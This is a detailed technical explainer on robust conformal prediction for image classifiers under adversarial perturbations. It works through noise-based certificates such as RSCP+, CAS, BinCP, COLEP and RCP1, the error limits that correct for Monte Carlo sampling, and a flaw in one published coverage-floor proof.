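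What remains is to limit how far an attack can raise ŝ for one test image. This takes Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the average of N independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by b or more with probability at most e^(−2Nb²). The same limit applies to falling short by b or more. Setting this probability equal to a small number β gives

b = √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

Three inequalities then connect the clean estimate to the attacked one:

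- s̄(x, y) ≤ ŝ(x, y) + b, with probability at least 1 − β (Hoeffding on the clean image),
- s̄(x̃, y) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s̄(x, y)) + r/σ), always (the Gaussian bound),
- ŝ(x̃, y) ≤ s̄(x̃, y) + b, with probability at least 1 − β (Hoeffding on the attacked image).

If the clean estimate for the true label is at most q and all three inequalities hold, then

ŝ(x̃, y) − b ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ).

RSCP+ includes every label that satisfies this condition. When q + b is 1 or more, the right-hand side counts as 1.

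Each of the two Hoeffding steps can fail with probability β, so RSCP+ sets q at level 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α. The clean estimate then exceeds q with probability at most α − 2β. Adding the two failure probabilities brings the total to at most α, so robust coverage is at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the calibration level is 90.2%. For the 4,750 calibration images that Yan and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, this moves q only slightly, from the 4,276th smallest score to the 4,286th.

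The Hoeffding steps are needed only for the true label of one test image, because coverage does not depend on whether the wrong labels enter the set. The last step also requires the user to draw the noise after the image arrives, so that the attacker can't tailor the perturbation to the noise.

### Why the repaired set can contain every label

The calibration level hardly changes, but the two b terms can be large. For 256 copies and β = 0.001,

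b = √(6.91/512) = 0.116.

With r/σ = 0.5, every label enters the set once q reaches about 0.64. Since ŝ is at most 1, the left-hand side of the condition is at most 1 − b = 0.884, and the right-hand side reaches 0.884 at that value of q. This is well below q = 0.884, above which q + b exceeds 1 and every label also enters.

The next table shows the effect of the number of copies for r/σ = 0.5 and β = 0.001. The third column gives the highest estimate ŝ(x̃, y) at which a label still enters the set when q = 0.41.

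| Noisy copies per image | b | Highest accepted score for q = 0.41 | Every label enters once q reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.116 | 0.830 | 0.64 |
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.721 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.644 | 0.92 |
| exact average | 0 | 0.607 | 1 |

With 256 copies, guarding against estimation error raises the cut-off by another 0.22, slightly more than the 0.20 for the attack itself.

Yan and colleagues tested RSCP+ with 256 copies, β = 0.001 and r/σ = 0.5. With both HPS and APS, the prediction sets contained all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet. Changing σ or the attack radius on CIFAR-10 made no difference. Thresholds in the trivial range are unsurprising for these networks. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about a quarter of noisy images, so to cover 90% of true labels, the sets must include many that the network does not rank first. These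 labels have probabilities below 0.5, often far below, so their HPS scores are high.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the individual scores are spread as widely as possible between 0 and 1. Yan and colleagues also tried the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance V actually observed among the N scores:

b′ = √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

The Bernstein limit can replace only the b for the attacked image, because the user never sees the clean image and can't measure the variance of its scores. For 256 noisy copies and β = 0.001, the second term of the Bernstein limit is already 0.070, so the limit is smaller than Hoeffding's 0.116 only if the copies' scores have a standard deviation below about 0.19. On CIFAR-10, RSCP+ still returned all ten labels when it used the Bernstein limit.

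Using more copies reduces b, but only in proportion to 1/√N, so halving b takes four times as many runs of the network. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* ran into the same problem in 2019 when certifying maps of which pixels matter most to a classifier. Its error limit had to hold for all 150,528 pixel values of an ImageNet image at once. With the usual 50 noisy copies, the limit was 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, which made the certificates useless, and reducing it to 0.031 took 8,192 copies. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski say earlier noise-based conformal methods need around 10,000 copies per image. For 4,750 calibration images, that means 47.5 million runs of the network before the first prediction, and another 10,000 for each test image.

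## How were the noise-based sets made smaller with fewer model runs?

With 256 noisy copies per image, RSCP+ returned every label, and running a network on 10,000 copies of each image is slow. But the RSCP+ guarantee holds for any network and any base score between 0 and 1, so Yan and colleagues could redesign both so that the correction for attacks enlarges the sets less. Later methods make better use of the scores on the noisy copies.

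### Reshaping the scores

Raising the threshold by M also lifts coverage on clean images above the target. The excess is roughly

M × density of true-label scores at q,

and it comes with larger sets. The attack radius and the noise fix M at r/σ, so Yan and colleagues lower the density instead. They do this by reshaping the base score before averaging. The Gaussian bound only requires the base score to stay between 0 and 1, so M is still r/σ, whatever the new shape.

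Their post-training transformation (PTT) has two steps. It first replaces a score with its rank among the true-label scores of 500 extra labelled images, divided by 500. A score higher than 450 of the 500 becomes about 0.9. This makes true-label scores roughly uniform between 0 and 1, whatever their distribution was before. PTT then applies a steep sigmoid:

new score = sigmoid((rank − 0.9)/T), with T = 1/400.

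The midpoint is 0.9 because the threshold for 90% coverage should lie near that rank. The sigmoid's slope there is 1/(4T) = 100, so it spreads out the nearby scores and cuts their density from 1 to 0.01. For example, it maps a rank of 0.89 to 0.018 and a rank of 0.91 to 0.982. Farther from the midpoint, it is almost flat.

These densities are for the base score, and averaging over noise blurs them. Yan and colleagues analyze synthetic data and take measurements on real data to support extending the argument from the base score to the averaged score. They also construct a case in which PTT may not help.

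PTT does not affect the coverage proof. Once the 500 images have fixed the transformation, the new score is just another function of an image and a label, and the rank argument works for any such function. Like the training images, the 500 images must be separate from the calibration images, so PTT uses 500 labelled images that could otherwise have gone into calibration.

The transformation never reverses the order of two scores, so without noise it would leave the prediction sets of standard conformal prediction unchanged. It makes a difference here because averaging the transformed scores gives a different result from transforming their average.

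With PTT and the same 256 copies, RSCP+ returned fewer than three labels on average on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet with HPS, PTT alone still gave all 1,000 labels, and the sets shrank only when Yan and colleagues also used the Bernstein limit. That limit is small when the noisy scores vary little, as they do when PTT pushes nearly all of an image's scores to the same end of the scale.

### Training the network for the correction

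Training a classifier to rank the true label first, as is ordinarily done, is not quite the same as training it to give small robust sets. Robust conformal training (RCT), also by Yan and colleagues, simulates RSCP during training. It builds on conformal training, which Stutz and colleagues proposed in 2021 for sets without robustness.

RCT splits each batch of training images in two, computes a threshold from one half, raises it by r/σ, and forms prediction sets for the other half. Gradient training needs quantities that change smoothly with the network's weights, but a label is either in a set or not. RCT therefore computes the threshold with a smooth form of sorting and gives each label a degree of membership between 0 and 1:

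c(x, y) = sigmoid((raised threshold − score of y)/T′),

where T′ is a temperature chosen for training. For an image x with true label y, the loss is

1 − c(x, y) + λ · max(0, total membership of all labels − κ).

The first part penalizes leaving out the true label, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes sets larger than an allowance κ. The scores are averages over a few noisy copies, as in RSCP.

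The user still calibrates the finished network on fresh images, so RCT does not affect the coverage guarantee, and poor training can only make the sets larger. In the experiments, adding RCT to PTT made the sets smaller on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, where the APS sets grew slightly.

### Using the whole distribution of noisy scores

RSCP and RSCP+ use only the average of the noisy scores, so they must allow for the half-space worst case, in which every score is 0 or 1. That case is impossible if the noisy copies of an image all have scores between 0.2 and 0.6, but the average alone is not enough to rule it out.

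*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example in which a network outputs 0.55 on every noisy copy of an input. Gaussian noise can reach any point, so the network must output 0.55 practically everywhere, and no attack can change the average. The bound based on the average still allows it to rise to 0.73 at r/σ = 0.5.

Their remedy is to bound the distribution one cutoff at a time. Let G(t) be the share of noisy copies of the clean image whose score for label y exceeds t:

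G(t) = P(s(x + v, y) > t).

A score of 0.3 exceeds every cutoff from 0 up to 0.3, so the average score is the area under G:

s̄(x, y) = ∫₀¹ G(t) dt.

For any single cutoff, "exceeds t" is a function with values 0 and 1, and the Gaussian bound applies to its average. An attack can therefore raise the share above t to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(G(t)) + r/σ). Adding up over all cutoffs gives

s̄(x̃, y) ≤ ∫₀¹ Φ(Φ⁻¹(G(t)) + r/σ) dt.

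In practice one uses a finite list of cutoffs 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_m = 1. G never rises as t increases, so its value at the lower end of each interval is valid for the whole interval:

s̄(x̃, y) ≤ Σⱼ (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(G(tⱼ)) + r/σ).

Suppose half of the noisy copies have a score of 0.21 and the other half 0.61, so the average is 0.41, and let r/σ = 0.5.

| Cutoffs | Share above, clean | Highest share above, attacked | Width × highest share |
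|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.21 | 1 | 1 | 0.210 |
| 0.21 to 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.277 |
| 0.61 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacked average is at most 0.487 when the bound uses the distribution, compared with 0.607 when it uses the average alone. The largest possible rise is therefore 0.077 instead of 0.197.

With exact shares and enough cutoffs, the new bound is never worse than the old one, because Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ) is concave in p, and the average of a concave function's outputs cannot exceed its output at the average input. The two bounds are equal when every noisy score is 0 or 1. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest that their bound could also improve the sets of Yan and colleagues. But the gain after PTT would probably be small, because PTT pushes most scores close to 0 or 1.

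Zargarbashi and colleagues introduced this bound to conformal prediction in a method called CAS (CDF-aware sets). The CDF, or cumulative distribution function, is 1 − G. The bound can be used in either proof of robust coverage.

### Correcting calibration images instead of test images

CAS can make its correction at test time or at calibration time. Correcting at calibration time needs far fewer bounds because it involves only the true labels. On CIFAR-10, with 204 calibration images and only 100 test images, it reduced computing time from 3.08 to 0.94 seconds. It saves time only on the bounds, because both options need the network's outputs on every noisy copy.

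Moving the correction also changes how CAS handles Monte Carlo error. RSCP+ needs Hoeffding's inequality for the clean test image, which the user never sees. The calibration images are available, so CAS can work with their observed scores. It uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which says that with probability at least 1 − β the observed and true shares differ by at most

√(ln(2/β)/(2N))

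at every cutoff at once, where N is the number of noisy copies.

CAS needs such a limit for every calibration image, and Yan and colleagues had warned that thousands of limits rarely all hold at once. Zargarbashi and colleagues address this by giving each limit a much smaller chance of failing and calibrating at a slightly higher coverage level to allow for the total chance of failure. The limits grow only slightly because they depend on the logarithm of β. With 10,000 copies, a single limit with β = 0.001 is 0.019. Dividing that β among 4,750 calibration images raises each limit to 0.028.

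The correction still does more harm to some distributions than to others. For example, a wrong label might score 1 on all 256 noisy copies of a test image. With β = 0.001, the DKW limit is 0.12, so CAS must allow for 12% of all possible noisy copies scoring 0. With r/σ = 0.5, that share could have been as high as 25% for noisy copies of the clean image. The label's conservative score is therefore 0.75, which may be low enough for the label to enter the set.

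If CAS corrects the calibration images instead, it applies the DKW limit only to true labels, whose scores tend to be more spread out. For the wrong label, it uses only a Bernstein limit on the average score, and that limit is 0.07 here because the label's scores do not vary. Zargarbashi and colleagues found that CAS gave clearly smaller sets this way, while RSCP did about equally well with either correction.

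CAS still needs many noisy copies of each image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski report that its prediction sets grow sharply with fewer than about 2,000 copies. Even with 2,000, it returned every label on ImageNet at a 90% coverage target.

### Counting how often the score passes a cutoff

For each label, BinCP (binarized conformal prediction) uses only the share of noisy copies whose score is at most a cutoff τ. The prediction set includes every label for which this share is at least p.

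The user can fix p and let calibration choose τ. For each calibration image, τᵢ is the p-quantile of the true label's scores on the noisy copies, which is the lowest cutoff at which a share p of the copies pass. If five copies have scores of 0.15, 0.20, 0.28, 0.45 and 0.70 and p = 0.6, then τᵢ = 0.28, because three of the five scores are at most 0.28. The cutoff τ is the k-th smallest of the τᵢ, with the usual k.

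Each τᵢ is itself a nonconformity score, low when the label fits well, so the rank argument guarantees coverage on clean images for any number of copies. BinCP's base score need not lie between 0 and 1, so it can use a network's raw outputs, which RSCP+ and CAS cannot use directly.

The user can instead fix τ and let calibration choose p. If the noisy scores have continuous, strictly increasing distributions, the two versions agree, in that fixing τ at the value found for some p gives back the same p. PTT comes close to the fixed-τ version because its steep sigmoid turns nearly every noisy score into 0 or 1, depending on whether the score's rank is below or above 0.9. The average is then roughly the share of copies that fail, while BinCP computes this share exactly by replacing the sigmoid with a step function.

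### One certificate for all images

Passing is a yes-or-no outcome, so the Gaussian bound applies directly. If a label passes on a share p of the clean image's cloud of noisy copies, then after an attack of radius r it still passes on a share of at least

p* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

For p = 0.6 and r/σ = 0.5, p* is 0.403. The user therefore keeps τ and lowers the required share from 60% to 40.3%.

The formula does not use the image or the label, so one calculation serves every calibration and test image. Lowering the calibration shares preserves their order, so lowering them all and then taking the k-th largest gives the same result as taking the k-th largest and lowering only that one. RSCP also has a single correction, but the later CAS does not, because its bound depends on the whole distribution for each image. A new attack radius changes only p*, so the user does not have to score the calibration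 images again.

Other certificates for yes-or-no outcomes can be used in the same place. For attacks limited in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski use a uniform-noise method by Levine and Feizi. It lowers the share by r/(2λ), where 2λ is the width of the noise. In one version of this noise, the share can be computed exactly, which removes Monte Carlo error.

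### The algorithm

With Gaussian noise, the shares are estimates and need error limits. Let N be the number of noisy copies per image, n the number of calibration images, K the number of labels and β the failure probability of each limit. With p fixed, the steps are:

1. For each calibration image, make N noisy copies and score the true label on each. Let τᵢ be the ⌈pN⌉-th smallest score.
2. Let τ be the k-th smallest τᵢ, with coverage level 1 − α + (n + K)β in place of 1 − α.
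3. Compute p↓, a lower confidence limit on the true share when ⌈pN⌉ of N copies pass.
4. Compute the required share p* = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p↓) − r/σ).
5. For the received image, make N new noisy copies. For each label, count the copies with a score of at most τ and compute an upper confidence limit on the true share.
6. Include every label whose upper limit is at least p*.

Step 2 uses a higher level to allow for the possibility that a limit fails. Each calibration image has exactly ⌈pN⌉ copies at or below its own τᵢ (ignoring ties), so the same limit p↓ applies to every calibration image. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski used p = 0.6 for images and found that small changes to it made no difference.

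### Why fewer copies are enough

The number of passing copies follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, so the Clopper–Pearson interval can bound the true share using exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit after j passes is the share at which j or fewer passes would have probability β. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin whatever the count. The Clopper–Pearson margin is somewhat smaller than Hoeffding's for shares near one half and much smaller for shares near 0 or 1, where a binomial count varies little.

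One example uses 190 calibration images, ten labels, 150 noisy copies, p = 0.6, r/σ = 0.5 and β = 0.00001. With this β, the probability that any of the 200 limits fails is at most 0.002.

| Error limit | p↓ | Required share p* | Passing copies needed out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (exact shares) | 0.600 | 0.403 | 61 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.423 | 0.244 | 16 |
| Hoeffding | 0.404 | 0.229 | 5 |

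The last column gives the number of observed passes at which a label's upper limit reaches p*. Suppose that on the attacked cat photograph, cat passes on 80 copies, dog on 30 and fox on 6. With exact shares, the set would be {cat}. Clopper–Pearson gives {cat, dog}, and Hoeffding gives {cat, dog, fox}. The two methods have similar values of p*, so most of the difference comes from the upper limits for unlikely labels. For fox, the upper limit is 0.15 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.24 with Hoeffding. To match the Clopper–Pearson result of 16 passes in 150, Hoeffding would need about 240 copies.

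Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found a larger gap in a simulation with normally distributed scores. For a cutoff one standard deviation above the mean, the Clopper–Pearson error from 100 copies was smaller than the Bernstein error for the average score from 250 copies.

BinCP has a larger advantage over CAS, because CAS must allow for error at every cutoff. Suppose a true label scores 0.10 on all 150 copies of a calibration image. With β = 0.00001, the DKW limit is 0.20, so CAS must count 20% of all possible copies as scoring 1. An attack could raise that share to 37%, which brings the worst-case average to 0.43. BinCP keeps τᵢ at 0.10 and applies the correction to the required share.

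When neither method corrected for Monte Carlo error, BinCP and CAS gave similar sets on ImageNet, so BinCP's advantage there comes mainly from the limits on that error. On CIFAR-10, about 150 noisy copies per image were enough for small sets. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski still call that many runs computationally intensive. RCP1, a later method they developed with Akhondzadeh, needs only one copy per image.

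### Adding logical rules

*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) improves the probabilities used to compute the score. Besides the main classifier, it trains "knowledge models" that each detect one concept, such as an octagonal shape or the word STOP. Logical rules such as "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon" and "if it contains the word STOP, it is a stop sign" connect the concepts to the labels.

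Every combination of labels and concepts starts with a weight, the product of the probabilities that the models give to its parts. COLEP multiplies this weight by e^w for each rule that the combination obeys, where w is the strength of the rule. A label's corrected probability is its share of the total weight. For the octagon rule, let a be the main classifier's probability of a stop sign and o the octagon model's probability. Only the combination "stop sign but no octagon" breaks the rule, so the corrected probability is

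a(o·e^w + 1 − o) / (a(o·e^w + 1 − o) + (1 − a)e^w).

Kang and colleagues describe an attacked speed-limit sign that the main classifier labels a stop sign with probability a = 0.9. The octagon model still detects no octagon (o = 0), so the corrected probability of a stop sign is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1e^w), which is 0.31 when w = 3.

The number of combinations doubles with each added concept. COLEP therefore computes the sums with probabilistic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications that give the exact result in one pass. It can also average several circuits with different rules, weighting each by how often it is right.

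COLEP certifies the result by using randomized smoothing to bound how far an attack can move each model's probability, then carrying these bounds through the circuit to the conformal score. Suppose an attack on a stop sign could push the main classifier's probability down to 0.20, but the probability from the model that detects the word STOP provably stays at 0.90 or above. With the rule "if it contains the word STOP, it is a stop sign" and w = 3, the corrected probability cannot fall below 0.63, so the correction lowers the sign's worst-case HPS score from 0.80 to 0.37.

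This helps only if the knowledge models are harder to fool than the main classifier, or at least fail on different images. Kang and colleagues prove that COLEP has higher certified coverage than a single model if the knowledge models are useful enough. They tested it on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and animal photographs. COLEP does not reduce the number of model runs, because each knowledge model needs its own noisy copies. Someone also has to supply the rules and the training labels for the concepts.

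COLEP also differs from the usual conformal step by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question with its own threshold. The prediction set contains the labels for which "yes" is a plausible answer. Kang and colleagues take the overall error to be the largest of the error levels for the separate questions. This follows if each label's threshold comes only from calibration images with that label, but their formula uses all the calibration images. For example, with ten equally common labels, always answering "no" is right for 90% of images on each question, but every prediction set is then empty.

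## What coverage is still guaranteed if the sets are not enlarged?

A user who thinks attacks are rare may not want larger sets for every image. They can instead keep the standard threshold q and work out how low an attack could push coverage. By the window formula, this floor is F(q − M), the probability that a clean true-label score is at most q − M. Nobody knows F exactly, so the floor has to come from data or from an argument that does not require F.

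### Reading a floor off the calibration scores

Gendler and colleagues estimate the floor from the calibration scores themselves. Their Theorem 2 amounts to counting the scores that are at most q − M. If there are j of them among n calibration images, the stated floor is

τ = j/(n + 1).

In the nine-score example with M = 0.20, j is 5 and the floor is again 0.5, below the nominal level of 0.8. When M is zero, j equals k and the floor is the usual guarantee.

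For noise-averaged scores, M is r/σ on the transformed scale. With r/σ = 0.5, this lowers a threshold of 0.41 to 0.233. If the nine scores were noise averages, five of them would lie below 0.233, so the coverage floor would again be 0.5.

By the window formula, coverage under attack is at least P(S ≤ q − M), where S is the clean score of the true label. The j-th smallest calibration score is at most q − M, so this probability is at least P(S ≤ j-th smallest calibration score), which equals j/(n + 1) by the rank argument.

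### The error in the proof

Massena and colleagues found that the last step is wrong. The rank argument shows that the test score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n + 1), provided k is chosen in advance. Here j depends on the same calibration scores used to validate it, which is a form of overfitting. The mismatch also appears in the theorem's statement, because coverage averaged over all calibration and test draws is a fixed number, whereas τ changes with every calibration set and can exceed it.

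Suppose that clean true-label scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and that an attack raises every test score by 0.20. With nine calibration images and α = 0.2, coverage under attack is 60%. But the theorem gives a floor of 70% whenever the seventh and eighth smallest calibration scores are at least 0.20 apart, which happens in 0.8⁹, or about 13%, of calibration sets. Coverage for those sets averages 64%, which is higher than 60% but still below the theorem's floor.

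The average of τ over many calibration sets is still a valid floor on coverage. In the earlier example of ten scores, from 0.05 to 0.72, each score can serve in turn as the test score, with the other nine used for calibration. The attack leaves five of the ten cases covered. The stated floor is 0.4 when the test score is one of the five lowest, 0.5 when it is 0.26, 0.30 or 0.33, and 0.3 when it is 0.41 or 0.72. These floors average 0.41, which is below the true coverage of 0.5. The same holds for any list of scores, because removing the test score from the list cannot increase the count. Gendler and colleagues plotted averages over 50 random splits, so their published floors are probably sound apart from the uncorrected Monte Carlo error.

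A user with a single calibration set can't rely on that average. One remedy is the DKW inequality, which limits the gap between observed and true shares even for a cutoff chosen after looking at the data. If the calibration images are independent draws, we can compute this limit with n images in place of N noisy copies and subtract it from τ. The result is a floor that holds for this calibration set with probability at least 1 − β. For β = 0.001, the deduction is 2.8 percentage points with 5,000 calibration images but 16 points with 150. The error in Theorem 2 therefore matters mostly for small calibration sets.

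Zargarbashi and colleagues repeat the mistake in the paper that introduced CAS. In the second part of Proposition 5.1, they replace the constant M with a separate bound for each image, count the calibration images whose worst-case score s⁺ is at most q, and compute the floor from that count. This gave higher floors on CIFAR-10 than the bound based on the average score alone. But they used the same calibration data to set both the threshold and the floor, and the calibration sets had only 100 to 150 examples. The first part of the proposition, which guarantees coverage for the enlarged sets, is unaffected.

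### Counting on fresh images

Massena and colleagues use extra data to restore the lower bound on coverage. The user first computes q from the calibration set in the ordinary way, then takes m further labelled images not used in training or calibration. For each image, the user computes the worst-case score s⁺ of the true label and checks whether it is at most q. If it is, no attack within the radius can remove the true label from the prediction set.

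The threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the new images, so each image passes independently with the same probability. That probability is a lower bound on coverage under every attack. The number of passes follows a binomial distribution, so the Clopper–Pearson bound, which BinCP also uses, gives a lower bound on the probability of passing from the observed count. For example, if 4,400 of 5,000 images pass, that probability is at least 86.2%, with 99.99% confidence.

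The result applies to the user's own threshold, whereas the standard guarantee averages over all possible calibration sets. But it requires more labelled images, and they must be independent draws from one distribution, not just exchangeable. It also holds only if the user fixes q before seeing the count. Trying several thresholds on the same images and keeping the one with the best floor would bring back the overfitting that the fresh data were meant to remove.

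With a 1-Lipschitz network and the sigmoid score, an attack of radius r can lower an output by at most r, so the true label is safe up to a radius equal to its output minus the cut-off t. With t = 0.294, a true label with an output of 0.400 is safe up to r = 0.106, and one with an output of 0.310 only up to 0.016. The floor at r is based on the share of images whose safe radius is at least r, so one run of the network per image gives the floor at every radius. A verifier such as CROWN can also supply s⁺, but it has to repeat its calculation for each radius.

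Massena and colleagues also calculate an upper limit on coverage from the share of images whose lowest score s⁻ in the ball is at most q. No alteration within the ball can raise coverage above this share. But the limit also allows for alterations that help the classifier, so it is of little use for judging coverage under a hostile attacker. Coverage measured under a real attack is a more useful upper limit on worst-case coverage.

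### One set of limits for every radius

A binomial bound holds for a single radius chosen beforehand. A user who wants to see how coverage declines as the attack grows needs a bound that holds for infinitely many radii at once. Theorem 3.3 of Massena and colleagues reduces the problem to a finite number of radii.

Let e(r) be the true probability that an image fails the check at radius r, which can only rise as r grows. For each k from 1 to m − 1, let r_k be the radius at which e(r) reaches k/m. These radii are unknown, but unlike τ, they depend only on the distribution of images and not on the m images drawn, so the binomial limit is valid at each of them. If the upper limit on the failure rate at each radius has at most a δ/(2m − 2) chance of being wrong, the chance that any of the m − 1 upper limits is wrong is at most δ/2. The other δ/2 is divided among the m − 1 lower limits, which makes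 2m − 2 limits in total.

Now take any radius r between r_k and r_{k+1}. The failure rate there is at most (k + 1)/m, only 1/m more than at r_k. The observed number of failures can't fall as the radius grows, so the upper limit at r is no lower than the upper limit at r_k. Hence

e(r) ≤ upper limit at r_k + 1/m ≤ upper limit at r + 1/m.

If e(r) jumps, several of the r_k coincide, and the proof uses radii just beyond the jump. This step assumes that the score is a continuous function of the image and that the space of images has no gaps. The extra 1/m, which is 0.02 percentage points for 5,000 images, appears in the appendix but not in the theorem as stated.

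The correction changes the limits only slightly because a binomial limit moves very slowly as its permitted error shrinks. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.0001, each limit may fail with a probability of about one in 100 million. If 4,400 images pass at some radius, the lower limit is then 85.2%. It would be 86.2% for a single radius, so covering every radius and the upper limits too lowers it by only one percentage point.

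### Audits of four image collections

The experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a version of ImageNet with smaller images and 200 classes) used 3,000 images to set the threshold and 5,000 to measure the floor. The ImageNet experiment used 15,000 and 35,000, respectively. δ was 0.0001 in every experiment. For the three smaller datasets, the curves are averages over 20 random choices of the two sets.

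On CIFAR-10, Massena and colleagues compared two ways of bounding the scores, and the Lipschitz bound gave higher coverage floors than CROWN. However, they used a 1-Lipschitz network trained for robustness with the Lipschitz bound, and a different network, small enough for the verifier to handle, with CROWN. The comparison therefore shows which combination of network and bound works better, but it doesn't show which bound is tighter on a given network. CROWN was too slow for the other three datasets, so the floors for those datasets cover only 1-Lipschitz networks.

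Other results from the same paper indicate how quickly coverage could fall. The upper limit at radius r, before the binomial correction, is the clean coverage of the sets that lip-rcp enlarges to withstand attacks of that radius. Those sets covered 97.4% of ImageNet test images at r = 0.02, against a target of 90%. About 7% of true labels therefore had scores just above the threshold, close enough that the bound allows an attack to move them across it. If about as many had scores just below the threshold, the floor on coverage at this radius would be near 83%. On CIFAR-10, enlarged sets from two 1-Lipschitz networks covered 92.8% and 94.9% at r = 0.03, and the same calculation gives floors of about 87% and 85%. These floors are estimates based on scores above the threshold, not audit results, but they suggest that standard sets from such networks lose a noticeable part of their guarantee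 at very small radii.

The statistical correction is small with this many images. At a pass rate of 88%, it is just under three percentage points with 5,000 images and about one with 35,000. Raising the floor would therefore mainly require a tighter bound on the score or a network whose outputs change more slowly as the input changes.

### Certifying the coverage probability

RCP1, the method that needs only one noisy copy per image, gives a floor without any bound on the score. Zargarbashi and colleagues add Gaussian noise once to each calibration image, score the noisy version, and set q as usual. When a test image arrives, they add fresh noise to it once and include every label whose score is at most q. Without any enlargement, coverage under an attack of radius r is still at least

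Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ).

The proof starts with clean images. As with RSCP+, adding independent noise to every image preserves exchangeability, so coverage on clean images is at least 1 − α.

Next, hold everything fixed except the noise v on the test image. The clean image x, its label y, the calibration images, their noise and the threshold q are then all constants. Let c be the probability, over draws of v alone, that the set contains the true label:

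c = P(s(x + v, y) ≤ q).

Whether a score is at most q is a yes-or-no property of the noisy image, so the half-space argument applies. If an attacker moves x by at most r, the probability remains at least

L(c) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − r/σ).

BinCP uses the same formula but has to estimate a share for every image. RCP1 does not require the value of c for any particular image, because its guarantee concerns only the average over images.

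Coverage under attack is the average of the attacked probabilities over all images and calibration sets, so it is at least the average of L(c). The rank argument has already shown that the average of c is at least 1 − α. It remains to show that the average of L(c) is at least L of the average, and this is true if L is convex, meaning that its slope rises as c rises. Write z = Φ⁻¹(c) and let φ be the standard bell-curve density. Then

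L′(c) = φ(z − r/σ)/φ(z) = exp(z · r/σ − r²/(2σ²)).

This slope grows with z, and z grows with c, so L is convex. Since L is also increasing,

coverage under attack ≥ average of L(c) ≥ L(average of c) ≥ L(1 − α).

The table gives an example of what the convexity step does when r/σ is 0.5. Each row describes a population in which clean coverage averages 90%.

| Probability c on the clean images | Average of L(c) |
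|---|---|
| 0.9 for every image | 78.3% |
| 1 for half the images, 0.8 for the other half | 81.7% |
| 1 for nine images in ten, 0 for the rest | 90% |

The worst case is when every image has the same c. In the bottom row, the noise never affects whether the set contains the true label, so the attack can't affect it either.

Convexity does not depend on the noise being Gaussian. The worst-case function for a lower bound fills pixel space in order, starting with the regions where the clean cloud is densest relative to the attacked one. As c grows, the function has to include regions where the attacked cloud is relatively denser. Each further unit of c therefore adds more to the attacked probability than the last, so the slope rises.

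### How low is the floor?

The guaranteed minimum coverage depends only on the nominal level and the ratio r/σ. For a nominal level of 90%, it is 78.3% at r/σ = 0.5, 61.1% at r/σ = 1 and 23.6% at r/σ = 2.

When Zargarbashi and colleagues attacked RCP1 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, measured coverage was higher than this lower bound. They describe the guarantee as very conservative because it uses no information about the scores or the images. The bound would be exact only if all images had the same c and each score crossed the threshold along a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack direction. A good classifier usually gives easy images a c close to 1. Still, a user can state the bound before running any experiment, with no data beyond the calibration set and no access to the network's internals.

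Like the standard guarantee, the floor holds on average over calibration sets. With 200 calibration images and a 90% target, coverage on noisy images without an adversarial perturbation has a standard deviation of about two percentage points across calibration sets. The convexity argument also works for a single calibration set if its own coverage on these images replaces 1 − α. At r/σ = 0.5, the floor is about 75% for a calibration set whose coverage is 88%, and about 82% for one whose coverage is 92%.

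### Choosing a higher nominal level

The formula can also be turned round. To guarantee 90% under attack, the user calibrates at the higher level

1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ)

with α = 0.1. The floor for this level is then exactly 90%. This is how RCP1 becomes a robust method in the full sense, and it does make the sets larger. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, and there is no Monte Carlo error to correct.

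| r/σ | Floor at a nominal 90% | Nominal level needed for a 90% floor | Fewest calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 96.3% | 26 |
| 1 | 61.1% | 98.9% | 88 |
| 2 | 23.6% | 99.95% | about 1,940 |

The last column gives the smallest calibration set with a finite threshold, 1/α′ − 1 images.

In experiments by Zargarbashi and colleagues on clean CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, RCP1 covered 96.6% at r = 0.25 and 99.0% at r = 0.5, close to the nominal levels of 96.3% and 98.9%. At r = 0.75, the nominal level is 99.73%, and a finite threshold requires about 370 calibration images. They had only about 200, so every set contained all ten labels. A larger calibration set would have given a finite threshold, but the sets might still have been large, because a threshold for 99.73% coverage has to admit some of the worst scores in the data.

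### Noise the attacker cannot predict

The attacker may know the network, the calibration images, their noise and the threshold, because the step that used the half-space bound held all of these fixed. The attacker must not know the noise v that the user will add to the test image.

If the user adds the same known v every time, the network receives x̃ + v, and the attacker can search for a small change to x that makes this one noisy image fail. This is an ordinary attack on a single image, and the smoothing bound does not cover it because it limits only an average over all noise draws. A fixed random seed in the software would create this weakness if the attacker could learn the seed. The coverage guarantee still holds on clean images when the noise is fixed, so a test without attacks would not reveal the problem.

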